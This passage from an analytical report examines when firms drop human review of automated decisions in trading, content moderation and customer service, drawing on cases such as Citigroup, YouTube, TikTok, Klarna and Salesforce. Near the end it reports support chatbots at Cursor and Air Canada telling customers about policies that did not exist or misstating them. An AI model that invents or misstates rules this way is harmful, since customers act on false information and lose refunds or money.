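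The algorithm was meant to sell the shares gradually over the rest of the day. While it was selling, other automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. The trader cancelled the rest at 9:10, 14 minutes after placing the order. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares outside Britain had briefly fallen by about 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

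Automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. The employees assigned to monitor trading did much less. The usual monitoring team had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order because of staff leave, and that desk did not pass on the 284 alerts the basket generated. A separate risk team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts. The risk team emailed the desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

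The trader's confirmation was nominal review. The trader could stop the order, and the second window showed the one number needed to spot the mistake. But a trader who routinely dismisses long lists of warnings is unlikely to read one carefully when it matters. Citigroup already had a better control in New York, where its desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013. The London desk had no such block. The bank's size cannot explain this difference, since both desks belonged to the same bank.

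We can't infer from either failure whether large firms remove review sooner than small ones. Regulators publish detailed accounts of errors that disturb whole markets, and a small firm rarely trades enough to disturb one.

### How much freedom firms give AI agents

The software at Knight and Citigroup followed fixed rules. Financial firms are now adopting AI agents, which can choose their own steps towards a goal, but seldom let them trade. The 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA drew responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 answered the detailed questions on agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

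| What firms let AI agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 2% is about two firms. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. For automated messages to customers, the figure was 34%.

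The 2% probably understates how often these firms have removed human review. An agent that acts within predefined rules may do so without anyone checking the individual case. As many as 46% of the firms may therefore have agents that make some decisions automatically, though many of these decisions could be as minor as resetting a password.

Another survey found a much higher figure, probably also because of how it defined autonomy. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy, which would be 58% of all the firms surveyed. The two results are compatible if the Alliance counted agents that follow predefined rules.

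In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, which 118 firms answered, 2% of uses of AI made decisions fully autonomously. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is the share of firms that had broadly autonomous agents, so the match is no evidence that autonomy stayed the same. A bank with 50 uses of AI, one of them autonomous, would add only one use to the 2024 figure but would count as a whole firm in the 2026 one. The 2024 question also covered older kinds of AI, such as statistical models that detect fraud.

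DIGIT does not break down the 2026 results by firm size. In 2024 the median large British bank had 39 uses of AI and the median large international bank had 49, compared with a median of nine across all firms. Large banks could therefore appear to lead on autonomy only because they use AI for more things, just as firms with more departments are more likely to report any AI use.

There is some evidence that newer and often smaller firms give agents more freedom. The law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey in which about 21% of financial firms had moved beyond pilot projects with agents. Burges Salmon thinks most of these are financial technology companies, whose specialised products have the relevant rules and risk limits built in. Large firms are, however, ahead of small ones in adopting AI in general.

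### What the largest trading firms allow

According to 凤凰网, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. Executives' public remarks partly support this. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that Citadel's interim technology chief described strict controls that keep agents inside designated environments, speaking at a conference in New York. Citadel encourages its stock-picking teams to use AI to challenge their ideas rather than to generate investment cases on its own. A Bridgewater partner said that keeping autonomous agents from creating security or operational risks was still unsolved.

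The report most plausibly means that a person must still approve an AI system's decisions before these firms act on them, or at least supervise the system closely. It can't mean that the firms approve every trade by hand, since they have used execution algorithms for years. That literal reading is also hard to reconcile with a fund that Bridgewater opened in 2024 with about $2 billion, which relies mainly on machine learning for its investment decisions.

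EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* describes agents JPMorgan is testing that go further, judging the state of the economy and dividing money between investments accordingly. The best of them beat a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds, with smaller swings in value. The tests used historical data, so they are consistent with a ban on letting AI decide real trades.

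The brokers Robinhood and Coinbase already let a customer's AI agent trade from the customer's account, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Says Its AI Investors Beat Traditional Portfolios in Tests*. If the agent picks bad investments, the customer bears most of the loss. JPMorgan would bear the loss itself if an agent invested the bank's own money badly, so it has more reason than the brokers do to keep a person in the process.

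### Why people still check newer AI

An execution algorithm decides how to carry out an order, and limits on that are easy to write. For example, the child orders should never add up to more than the parent order, a check that would have exposed Knight's fault almost at once. An agent that chooses investments can make a bad decision without breaking any such limit. If it misreads a carmaker's accounts and buys $10 million of shares, the order may look normal. Someone has to examine the reasoning behind the trade to catch the mistake.

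Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that the outputs of generative AI cannot always be explained and that its objectives may be unclear, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. Many firms also buy their AI from suppliers. In the 2026 survey, only 24% said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. A firm that cannot predict how a system will fail has good reason to keep a person who can overrule it, even if that person does not fully understand the system.

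Traders expect to keep their jobs for a while. In St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026), they cite the danger of agents going rogue and the value of relationships with other people in the market. They have an interest in believing this, but a large trade in a thinly traded bond may well depend on knowing whom to call.

Regulators also worry that if many agents respond to the same signals, they may all sell at once and make a fall in prices worse. The Bank of England is testing for this kind of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In November 2026 its Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous AI could amplify market swings, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports. Goldstein (2026), in a paper for a European Central Bank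 conference, argues that AI trading can also make assets harder to trade and prices less informative. But other investors bear most of this harm, so it gives a single firm little reason to pay for a reviewer. The reviewer would also see only that firm's orders, each of which might look sensible.

Firms can afford to have people review investment decisions mainly because those decisions are less urgent than a market maker's pricing decisions. Suppose an agent proposes a $10 million investment that it expects to earn 2%, or $200,000, over 20 trading days. If the gain builds up evenly, an hour's delay costs about $1,500. Adding $200 for the reviewer's time brings the cost of the review to about $1,700. If a mistake would cost the firm $200,000 and the reviewer catches half of all mistakes, the review is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 1.7%.

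Competition could change this. If rivals' agents found the same opportunity and used it up within a day, an hour's delay would cost about $31,000, and review would be worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake were above 31%. The firm would then have to trust the agent or leave these opportunities to others. A small fund making the same investment would face the same pressure. More accurate agents would also weaken the case for review, even without faster rivals. Some firms already find review hard to sustain. Jakubowski's *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (2026) reports that industry participants told the Bank of England in February 2026 that their usual ways of validating and controlling AI were under strain.

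## Content moderation: when there is too much to review

Content moderation means deciding which posts, pictures and videos may stay on an online platform. A large platform's users post so much that people could not review it all, even if speed didn't matter and the platform had no rivals. Trading firms, by contrast, drop human review because people are too slow.

### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a video to a large platform, software first turns it into a short code and compares that code with those of material the platform has already banned, such as known images of child abuse. This step is called upload matching, and a match blocks the video at once. If nothing matches, a classifier (a model trained on earlier moderation decisions) scores how likely the video is to break a rule. Software removes videos with very high scores, sends those with middling scores to a queue for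 human reviewers and leaves the rest up unless a user reports them. The uploader can appeal a removal, and a person may then look at the video for the first time.

The table follows one day's posts on an invented platform with 150 million users who each post twice a day.

| What happens to the post | Share | Posts a day | Does a person see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches banned material and is blocked | 0.1% | 300,000 | Only on appeal |
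| Gets a very high score and is removed | 1% | 3,000,000 | Only on appeal |
| Gets a middling score | 0.3% | 900,000 | Yes |
| Gets a low score and stays up | 98.6% | 295,800,000 | Only if a user reports it |

If a review takes 20 seconds, reading all 300 million posts would take about 1.7 million hours a day. The platform would need about 390,000 reviewers working six hours a day, five days a week. Reviewing only the queue of posts with middling scores takes about 1,200 reviewers.

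YouTube also receives far more video than its reviewers could watch. Users upload more than 500 hours a minute, or 720,000 hours a day, according to an older estimate in TechRadar's *YouTube releases data on removal of rules-breaking videos*. Watching all of it at normal speed would take about 168,000 reviewers on the same schedule, and YouTube had about 10,000 in 2020.

Whether a platform can afford to have people review every post depends more on revenue per post than on the number of posts. At $10 an hour, a 20-second review costs 5.6 cents, so reviewing everything posted by a user who posts twice a day costs about $41 a year. If advertising brings in $30 a year per user, full review would cost more than the platform's entire revenue, whether it has 1,500 users or 150 million. The larger platform would also have to find 390,000 people to hire.

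Volume also doesn't prevent a platform from having people review everything it removes. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). If each review took a minute, about 8,000 reviewers could check all of them within the quarter, which would cost around $31 million at $10 an hour.

Another reason for platforms to remove posts before a person reviews them is that a harmful video spreads while it waits in a queue. Platforms could still have someone check removals afterwards, but they would pay for the reviewers, while most of the benefit would go to users whose videos the software had wrongly removed.

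### YouTube without most of its reviewers

In the spring of 2020, the pandemic gave YouTube a reason unrelated to cost or competition to do without much of its human review. Normally its software flagged suspicious videos and reviewers decided whether they broke the rules. When YouTube sent reviewers home in March, it let software remove videos that nobody had checked, according to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*. The alternative was to remove only as many videos as the remaining reviewers could check, which would have left more harmful ones up.

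The table shows the results. The figures for late 2019 come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*, and the 2020 appeals figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The last row, from Google's *Transparency Report*, covers one quarter from 2024 or earlier.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Appeals that succeeded |
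|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 23,000 | 22% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |
| A later quarter | 9.1 million | 369,000 | 46,000 | 13% |

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, YouTube's video removals and the appeals against them both nearly doubled, so uploaders were about as likely to appeal as before. But their appeals were twice as likely to succeed, and YouTube reinstated almost four times as many videos.

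Nobody knows how many of the 11.4 million removals were mistakes. If unappealed removals were mistaken as often as appealed ones, the total would be more than 5 million. The true number is probably much lower, because uploaders who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal. According to YouTube, reviewers in normal times clear millions of software-flagged videos each quarter, which is more informative than this estimate about what they contribute.

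The experiment does not isolate the effect of removing review, because YouTube also set its software to flag more videos. It accepted lower accuracy in areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled, so some of the extra mistakes came from this change. People may also have uploaded different videos during lockdown. Nobody counted the harmful videos that reviewers would have caught and the software missed.

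YouTube kept people involved where a mistake would do the most damage, but in effect moved human review from before a removal to after it. It added staff to handle appeals. It issued strikes, penalties that can lead to an uploader losing a whole channel, for unreviewed removals only when it was very confident that the video broke the rules.

By September 2020, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. The *Financial Times*, quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020), reported that the software had removed too many acceptable videos. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the newspaper that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter (2020). YouTube (2023) reported removing 5.6 million videos in the last quarter of 2022, close to the pre-pandemic level.

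The lower success rate of appeals in the later quarter may reflect the reviewers' return, better software or weaker appeals. The late-2019 figures are also not fully comparable with the rest. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, Google changed how it counted appeals in June 2020 and revised its figures for reinstatements in late 2019.

This is good evidence that review was valuable to YouTube. The company had already paid for the software and had just run for months with few reviewers, yet it brought them back, and no rival had forced either decision. The episode doesn't show whether size matters, because no small platform went through the same change with comparable records. A small platform with a worse classifier might have lost more by sending its reviewers home, or it might have had so few posts that its owner could read them all.

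The episode also shows why the share of removed videos that software detected first, which platforms often publish, is misleading. At YouTube this share was 81% in the third quarter of 2018, according to YouTube (2018), about 90% in late 2019 and 95% in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). It rose by only about five points when YouTube lost much of its human review, because it measures who found a video, not who decided to remove it. Android Central confused the two when it described the videos flagged by software in 2019 as removed without human involvement.

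### The European database of moderation decisions

The best data for comparing platforms come from the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. When a platform restricts a post or account, it must tell the user why and send a record of the decision to a public database. Each record shows whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. The law has extra rules for very large platforms, which at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, visit each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

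*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed all 630 million records that eight very large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. The table gives its figures, except those marked with an asterisk, which come from two studies of the DSA Transparency Database's first months: *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) for YouTube, and *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) for Snapchat and LinkedIn.

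| Platform | Monthly users in the EU | Decisions in the database | Decisions per user | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 479 million | 51.9 million | 0.11 | 28%* |
| Instagram | 289 million | 53.2 million | 0.18 | 0% |
| Facebook | 262 million | 184.1 million | 0.70 | 0% |
| TikTok | 178 million | 169.3 million | 0.95 | 91% |
| Snapchat | 97 million | 2.5 million | 0.03 | some* |
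| Pinterest | 85 million | 169.1 million | 2.00 | about 0% |
| X | 65 million | 0.2 million | 0.003 | about 0% |
| LinkedIn | 55 million | 0.2 million | 0.003 | 0%* |

Automation does not rise with the number of users. TikTok is far more automated than the others but has fewer than half as many users as YouTube. Automation also does not clearly rise with the number of decisions. Facebook, TikTok and Pinterest each submitted between 169 million and 184 million decisions, and only TikTok labelled a substantial share of them as fully automated.

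The early data fit the idea that volume drives automation. Across the eight platforms, *The DSA Transparency Database* found a correlation of 0.9 between the number of decisions per user and an index of how far decisions were automated. But eight platforms is a very small sample, and the effect could run the other way, because a platform that lets software remove posts will remove more of them.

Differences between services with the same owner suggest that the type of decision matters more than the size of the firm. Google owns YouTube, Google Maps and Google Shopping. *Automated Transparency* reports that, in the early data, Maps and Shopping made most or all of their decisions automatically, while YouTube did so for just over a quarter. A fake restaurant review or a banned product listing may be easier for software to judge than a political video, and the person who posted it probably minds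 less if the software gets it wrong.

Much of the table may reflect how platforms label their decisions rather than how they make them. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in the summary reports that the law also requires, but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated. Pinterest reported very high levels of full automation in its summary and almost none in the database. X reported making nearly all its decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

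Some of this confusion is understandable. Suppose a reviewer bans one picture and software then removes 9,999 copies of it. A platform could reasonably record all 10,000 decisions as partly automated, or record one as human and the other 9,999 (99.99%) as fully automated.

Many decisions are also missing from the database. YouTube's summary for the second half of 2025 lists about 30 million removals and other restrictions that YouTube imposed on user content, on its own initiative, for breaking its rules. The database has 170,000. X submits only decisions about illegal content, so the 21 million decisions it made under its own rules don't appear. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the database falls short of its objectives, which include letting outsiders scrutinise moderation. The European Commission met the platforms on 2 December 2026 to discuss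 such inconsistencies (*Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*).

Even complete records would omit the most common automatic decision, which is to leave a post up. Such decisions make up 98.6% of all decisions on the invented platform above. A platform that removed nothing would have no entries in the database, and so no recorded automatic decisions, even if no person had checked any posts.

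Counts of removals and appeals also don't show whether moderation is accurate, as Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Measuring accuracy requires both precision, the share of posts the software flagged that really broke the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that it flagged. Very large platforms now have to report both. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6%. If that applies to its fully automated decisions, about 3.7 million of them were wrong in six months, or 20,000 a day, so even a very accurate classifier makes enough mistakes to occupy a large appeals team.

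The figures are hard to compare across platforms. Facebook reported a recall of 52%, which would mean its software missed nearly half of what it should have caught. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' videos and 99.96% for advertisements, figures so far apart that they probably don't measure the same thing.

### Small platforms

Even LinkedIn, the smallest of the eight platforms in the table, has 55 million monthly users in the EU. The law exempts the smallest firms from many of its duties, so comparing large platforms with small ones requires other sources, and these provide little evidence.

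On a gardening forum with 1,500 members who each post twice a day, reading every post at 20 seconds each would take about 17 hours a day. Paying people to do it would cost about $61,000 a year, which a forum like this could not afford. But if a dozen volunteers already read most of the posts because they like gardening, the forum gets nearly complete human review for free. In the case-level rule for when to review, *c* falls to zero, so almost any post is worth reviewing.

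Large sites can use volunteer moderators too. Reddit, which the EU classified as a very large platform in August 2026, relies on them to moderate its individual communities, alongside its own staff and software. Its future reports may show whether people can still make many of the moderation decisions on a very large platform.

A forum without enough volunteers can pay to use a classifier. At a tenth of a cent per post, checking every post would cost the gardeners about $1,100 a year. Checking uploads against known abuse images can be cheaper still, since Microsoft offers its PhotoDNA tool free to qualifying organisations. If the forum's owner lets the classifier remove posts and never reviews its decisions, the forum's moderation will be more automated than TikTok's.

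The owner would also struggle to notice mistakes. If the classifier removes posts at the same rate as on the invented large platform and 3% of authors appeal, the forum gets about one appeal a day and the large platform gets 99,000. The owner could take weeks to realise that the classifier treats advice on slug poison as a threat.

Other small platforms have very little moderation of any kind. In 2023 David Thiel and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined about 325,000 posts on the largest servers of a network that includes Mastodon, many of them run by volunteers. In two days they found 112 matches with known child abuse material. Many of these servers did not have upload matching, which is designed to catch such material. Small platforms like these did not remove human review or replace it with software.

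Small platforms can therefore range from almost full human review to full automation or hardly any moderation. An average would hide this variation, so it would be a poor basis for saying that large platforms automated first.

### Job cuts at TikTok

TikTok has cut its moderation staff repeatedly since 2025. In August 2025 it put more than 400 jobs in London at risk. It said it wanted to concentrate the work in fewer places and was investing in AI to moderate more content, according to The Independent. It later told a committee of British MPs that the cuts would improve the "efficacy of moderation", but the committee complained that TikTok had not shared the data behind this claim, according to MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025).

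TikTok cut more jobs in July 2026, in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. It described the cuts as a "reorganisation" to bring staff together in key hubs and did not attribute them to AI (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). In Dublin, it planned a net cut of about 300 jobs after creating 320 new ones (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026). It also decided to close its Nashville office, which employed 250 people, including moderators (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026).

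A firm can cut moderation jobs without reducing human review. According to Channel 103, Sky News understood that agency workers in other countries would replace some of the London moderators. The agency workers' reviews may be worse if they have less time or don't know British slang, but people would still make the decisions.

TikTok's records in the European database show no shift to automation over this period. It labelled 92% of its decisions as fully automated in the database's first months and 91% in the second half of 2025. The later figure predates the 2026 cuts, and neither covers Britain. Still, TikTok seems to have automated most removals well before it began cutting moderators in London. The remaining reviewers handle cases the software can't settle, which include terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm, according to Lynda Ouazar, a former moderator quoted by Elton.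 Losing these reviewers could matter a great deal even if the share of automated decisions hardly changed.

TikTok has not mentioned a rival in any of its public explanations for the cuts. This is only weak evidence against the claim that competition drove them, since a company would be unlikely to tell MPs that it was cutting safety staff to keep up with a rival. But the cuts are not evidence for the claim either, because TikTok would benefit from cheaper labour and better software even without competitors. Better evidence would be internal documents that compare TikTok's moderation costs with those of its rivals, or cuts that consistently follow a rival's.

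### Meta's posts and product reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also moved moderation work to AI. In a May 2025 enforcement report, it wrote that large language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. It had started using them to remove posts from reviewers' queues when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rule. Its stated reason was to free reviewers for posts more likely to be harmful. This is exception handling with a better filter, and it would make sense even for a platform with no rivals.

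At the appeal stage, regulation is countering the pressure to remove human review. Meta has committed to making it easier for EU users to report illegal content and challenge its decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*.

Meta has also automated a different kind of review. Employees used to assess whether a new feature might, for example, violate privacy or harm children before it was released. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before release. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. The documents suggested that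 it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including risks to young people.

Volume cannot explain this change, because Meta releases far fewer features than its users write posts. A bad feature can also affect billions of people. If an assessment costs $5,000, a harmful release costs Meta $50 million and reviewers catch half of the harmful releases, an assessment is worth paying for whenever the chance that a release is harmful is above 0.02%.

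Most of the cost of these reviews probably comes from delay. If a feature would earn $1 million a week, a two-week wait costs $2 million, and the cut-off rises to about 8%. NPR linked the change to Meta's efforts to move faster as competition grew from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap. This is the clearest sign of competitive pressure among the changes at TikTok and Meta, although the explanation came from NPR's reporters and not from Meta. Even a monopolist would rather earn the $1 million a week sooner, so competition adds to the cost of waiting only if users would leave for a rival that released the feature first. A small rival may never have had a risk assessment to automate.

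## Customer service: when customers notice that the person has gone

When a support bot wrongly refuses a refund, the shopper usually knows at once and can buy elsewhere next time. A plumber refused a loan may never learn that the credit score was wrong, and someone whose video YouTube wrongly removes has few other places to find the same audience. Firms that replace support staff with software save money immediately, but because their own customers see the mistakes, they have more reason than a bank or a platform to reverse the decision. They can also do so more easily.

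### From a question to a refund

Suppose a shopper tells an online shop that a £40 lamp arrived broken. The support system looks up the order and finds the relevant part of the returns policy, and a language model uses both to write a reply. If the shop has connected the system to its payment software, the system can also take actions such as refunding the £40 or cancelling the order. The shop limits what the system may do alone. An employee takes over when a case exceeds those limits, when the system's confidence is low or when the shopper asks for a person.

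| Step | Example | Does a person review an automated decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The bot explains the returns policy | No |
| Small action | The bot refunds £40 | No |
| Large action | The bot proposes a £400 refund and an employee approves it | Yes, before the decision |
| Refusal | The bot says the policy does not cover the lamp | Only if the shopper objects and reaches someone who can overrule the bot |
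| Handover | The bot passes on an unusual case without deciding it | No, the employee makes the decision |

A bot's answer can have the same effect as a decision. If a shop's bot wrongly says that the refund policy excludes broken lamps, the shopper may never ask for a refund, and the shop will have no record of a refusal.

Much of what support staff do is not human review. An employee who tells a customer that a payment has arrived is not checking an automated decision, so a firm can replace that employee with a bot without removing any review. Hiding the firm's phone number from customers whose refunds the bot has refused can remove review even if no one loses their job.

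### Savings now, losses later

Suppose a conversation costs $6 with a person and $2 with a bot. A firm with a million conversations a year would save $4 million by switching to the bot. Suppose also that the bot's mistakes drive away one customer for every fifty conversations, and that each would have brought in $300 of profit, spread evenly over three years. The firm would then lose $6 of profit per conversation to save $4, so it would do better to keep its staff.

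About 1,700 customers leave in the first month, which reduces that month's profit by at most $14,000. The monthly loss grows as more customers leave, but it takes two years to exceed the monthly saving, so a manager who judges the bot on its first year will consider it a success.

Customers can leave only if they have somewhere else to go, so in this example competition protects the human staff. A monopolist would keep the whole $4 per conversation. Competition can also put those staff at risk, by making managers afraid of adopting new technology too late. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% of whom said that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the benefits. That supports the idea that competition speeds up adoption, but the survey question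 was about investment, not removing people from decisions.

A firm can also bring back human support relatively cheaply, by hiring staff or using an outsourcing company, without rebuilding anything else. By contrast, a market maker that went back to approving each price by hand would immediately start losing money.

### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced an AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. After a month, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. The assistant dealt with refunds, cancellations and disputes as well as questions, so it may have made some decisions automatically. Customers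 could still ask for a person.

Many of the conversations must have been simple. If 700 agents each worked 160 hours a month, they would have less than three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations, unless they handled several at once. According to the trade news site CX Dive (2026), Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers often just wanted to know whether they had paid. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant, found it recited Klarna's documents and quickly passed difficult questions to a person.

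In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, which led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. The reversal described in news reports was small. Ivanova reports that Klarna had two new freelance agents in a pilot scheme, and that a spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna still used a few thousand human agents through outsourcing companies, and hoped that the new freelancers would eventually replace them.

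Siemiatkowski told investors that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Yet CX Dive (2025) reports that Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose to $50 million in the third quarter, from $42 million a year earlier. Both can be true because Klarna had 32% more active users, and its cost per active user fell from about 49 cents to 44 cents. That is a modest improvement for an assistant that handles two-thirds of inquiries, though this budget covers more than answering customers.

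Klarna says customers are as satisfied with the assistant as with people. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers complained of generic answers and that the assistant struggled with complicated questions. Both accounts could be true, since average satisfaction can be high even if the assistant handles a small number of difficult cases badly. Those are also the cases where a customer most needs someone to overrule the software. Leggett also wondered whether Klarna had presented its savings with its September 2025 stock market listing in mind.

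In February 2026 Siemiatkowski still expected Klarna's own staff to fall from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs (Fortune, 2026). He also described human help as a future "VIP experience" but promised it to everyone who wants it. If Klarna instead reserves human help for its best customers, the others will lose the chance to have a person review a refusal.

The episode is good evidence that Klarna, a large firm, thought it had cut too far and changed its mind more because of concern about its customers than because of law, but it is weak evidence about human review. Klarna has not published how often its human agents overrule the assistant.

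### Salesforce's 4,000 support jobs

Salesforce sells software that companies use to manage their customers, including Agentforce, a system for building AI agents. In autumn 2024 it began using Agentforce on its own help site. About a year later, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). AI agents and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* mentions redeployment alongside the savings, so some of the 4,000 moved to other jobs at the company.

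The equal scores do not show that the software would have done as well with the employees' cases, which Salesforce describes as more complex.

Salesforce also found that its AI was handing too few conversations to people. According to VentureBeat, managers had celebrated a handover rate of only 1%, but later raised it to 5% to get better results for customers. Bernard Slowey, the executive in charge, has separately said that the rate was 26% at launch, so it may have fallen a long way before Salesforce raised it. A low handover rate can mean that the software solved the problem or that the customer could not reach a person.

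The company's other figures suggest some customers did get stuck. Salesforce says Agentforce resolved about 76% of queries without a person and escalated 5%. That leaves 19%, or about 320,000 of the 1.7 million conversations it had handled by then. Some of these customers may have found the answer elsewhere on the site, and others may have given up.

The reported resolution rate has also fallen. Salesforce (2025) reported a rate of around 85% in mid-2025, while CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* gives 70% of 4.3 million inquiries in 2026. The software may be taking on harder questions, or Salesforce may have changed what it counts as resolved. CX Today recommends asking how many customers come back with the same problem, which would show whether the solutions last.

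Salesforce had a reason to automate early that most firms lack, because it was advertising its own product. Benioff called the company "customer zero" for Agentforce. The relevant competition may therefore have been between sellers of AI agents, and a small seller would have had the same reason to automate early.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 jobs. Forty-five of them were in customer service, where a new "voice bot" would answer incoming calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls reaching staff. Union members said that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's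 workplace tribunal.

In August the bank backed down. It told Information Age that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 jobs were not redundant. The employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles in the bank or take redundancy.

This reversal involved under 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact centre staff. It restored jobs, but callers had been able to reach an employee throughout. It came about because employees noticed the problem and a union had the means to contest the decision, not because customers left. A small firm with no union could have made the same mistake and not reversed it, or its owner might have heard the phones ringing and avoided it.

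The bank did not give up on automation, and job cuts continued across the industry. In November 2026 members of parliament questioned the heads of Australia's four biggest banks about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring, as The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports.

### When a bot invents a policy

Support bots at smaller companies make errors too. In April 2025 some users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing code, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed support and got a reply from "Sam", who said that each subscription covered only one device. Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such policy. The logouts were caused by a fault in how the software kept users logged in.

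Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had only a few dozen employees at the time but hundreds of thousands of users. Many were programmers who read the same online forums, and some announced there that they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the founders, soon apologised publicly and said the company would label AI replies. The threat of losing customers brought a quick response because one user published the bot's reply and others could see that it was wrong. If the bot had told each user something different, they might not have realised that its answers were wrong.

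Air Canada took much longer to correct a similar error. In November 2022 its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that passengers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this for trips already taken. Air Canada refused Moffatt's application.

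Moffatt did reach an employee, who admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading but offered only a $200 coupon towards a future flight. Reaching a person was of little use because the employee would not, or could not, change the outcome. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. (The $880 that Ivanova gives is roughly what Moffatt had asked for.)

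These two cases provide little evidence about whether size affects when firms remove review, since both the small company and the large one let a bot answer unsupervised. Anysphere may never have had a support team big enough to check every reply, which would make it more like New Lender than Old Bank.

### AI that helps employees answer

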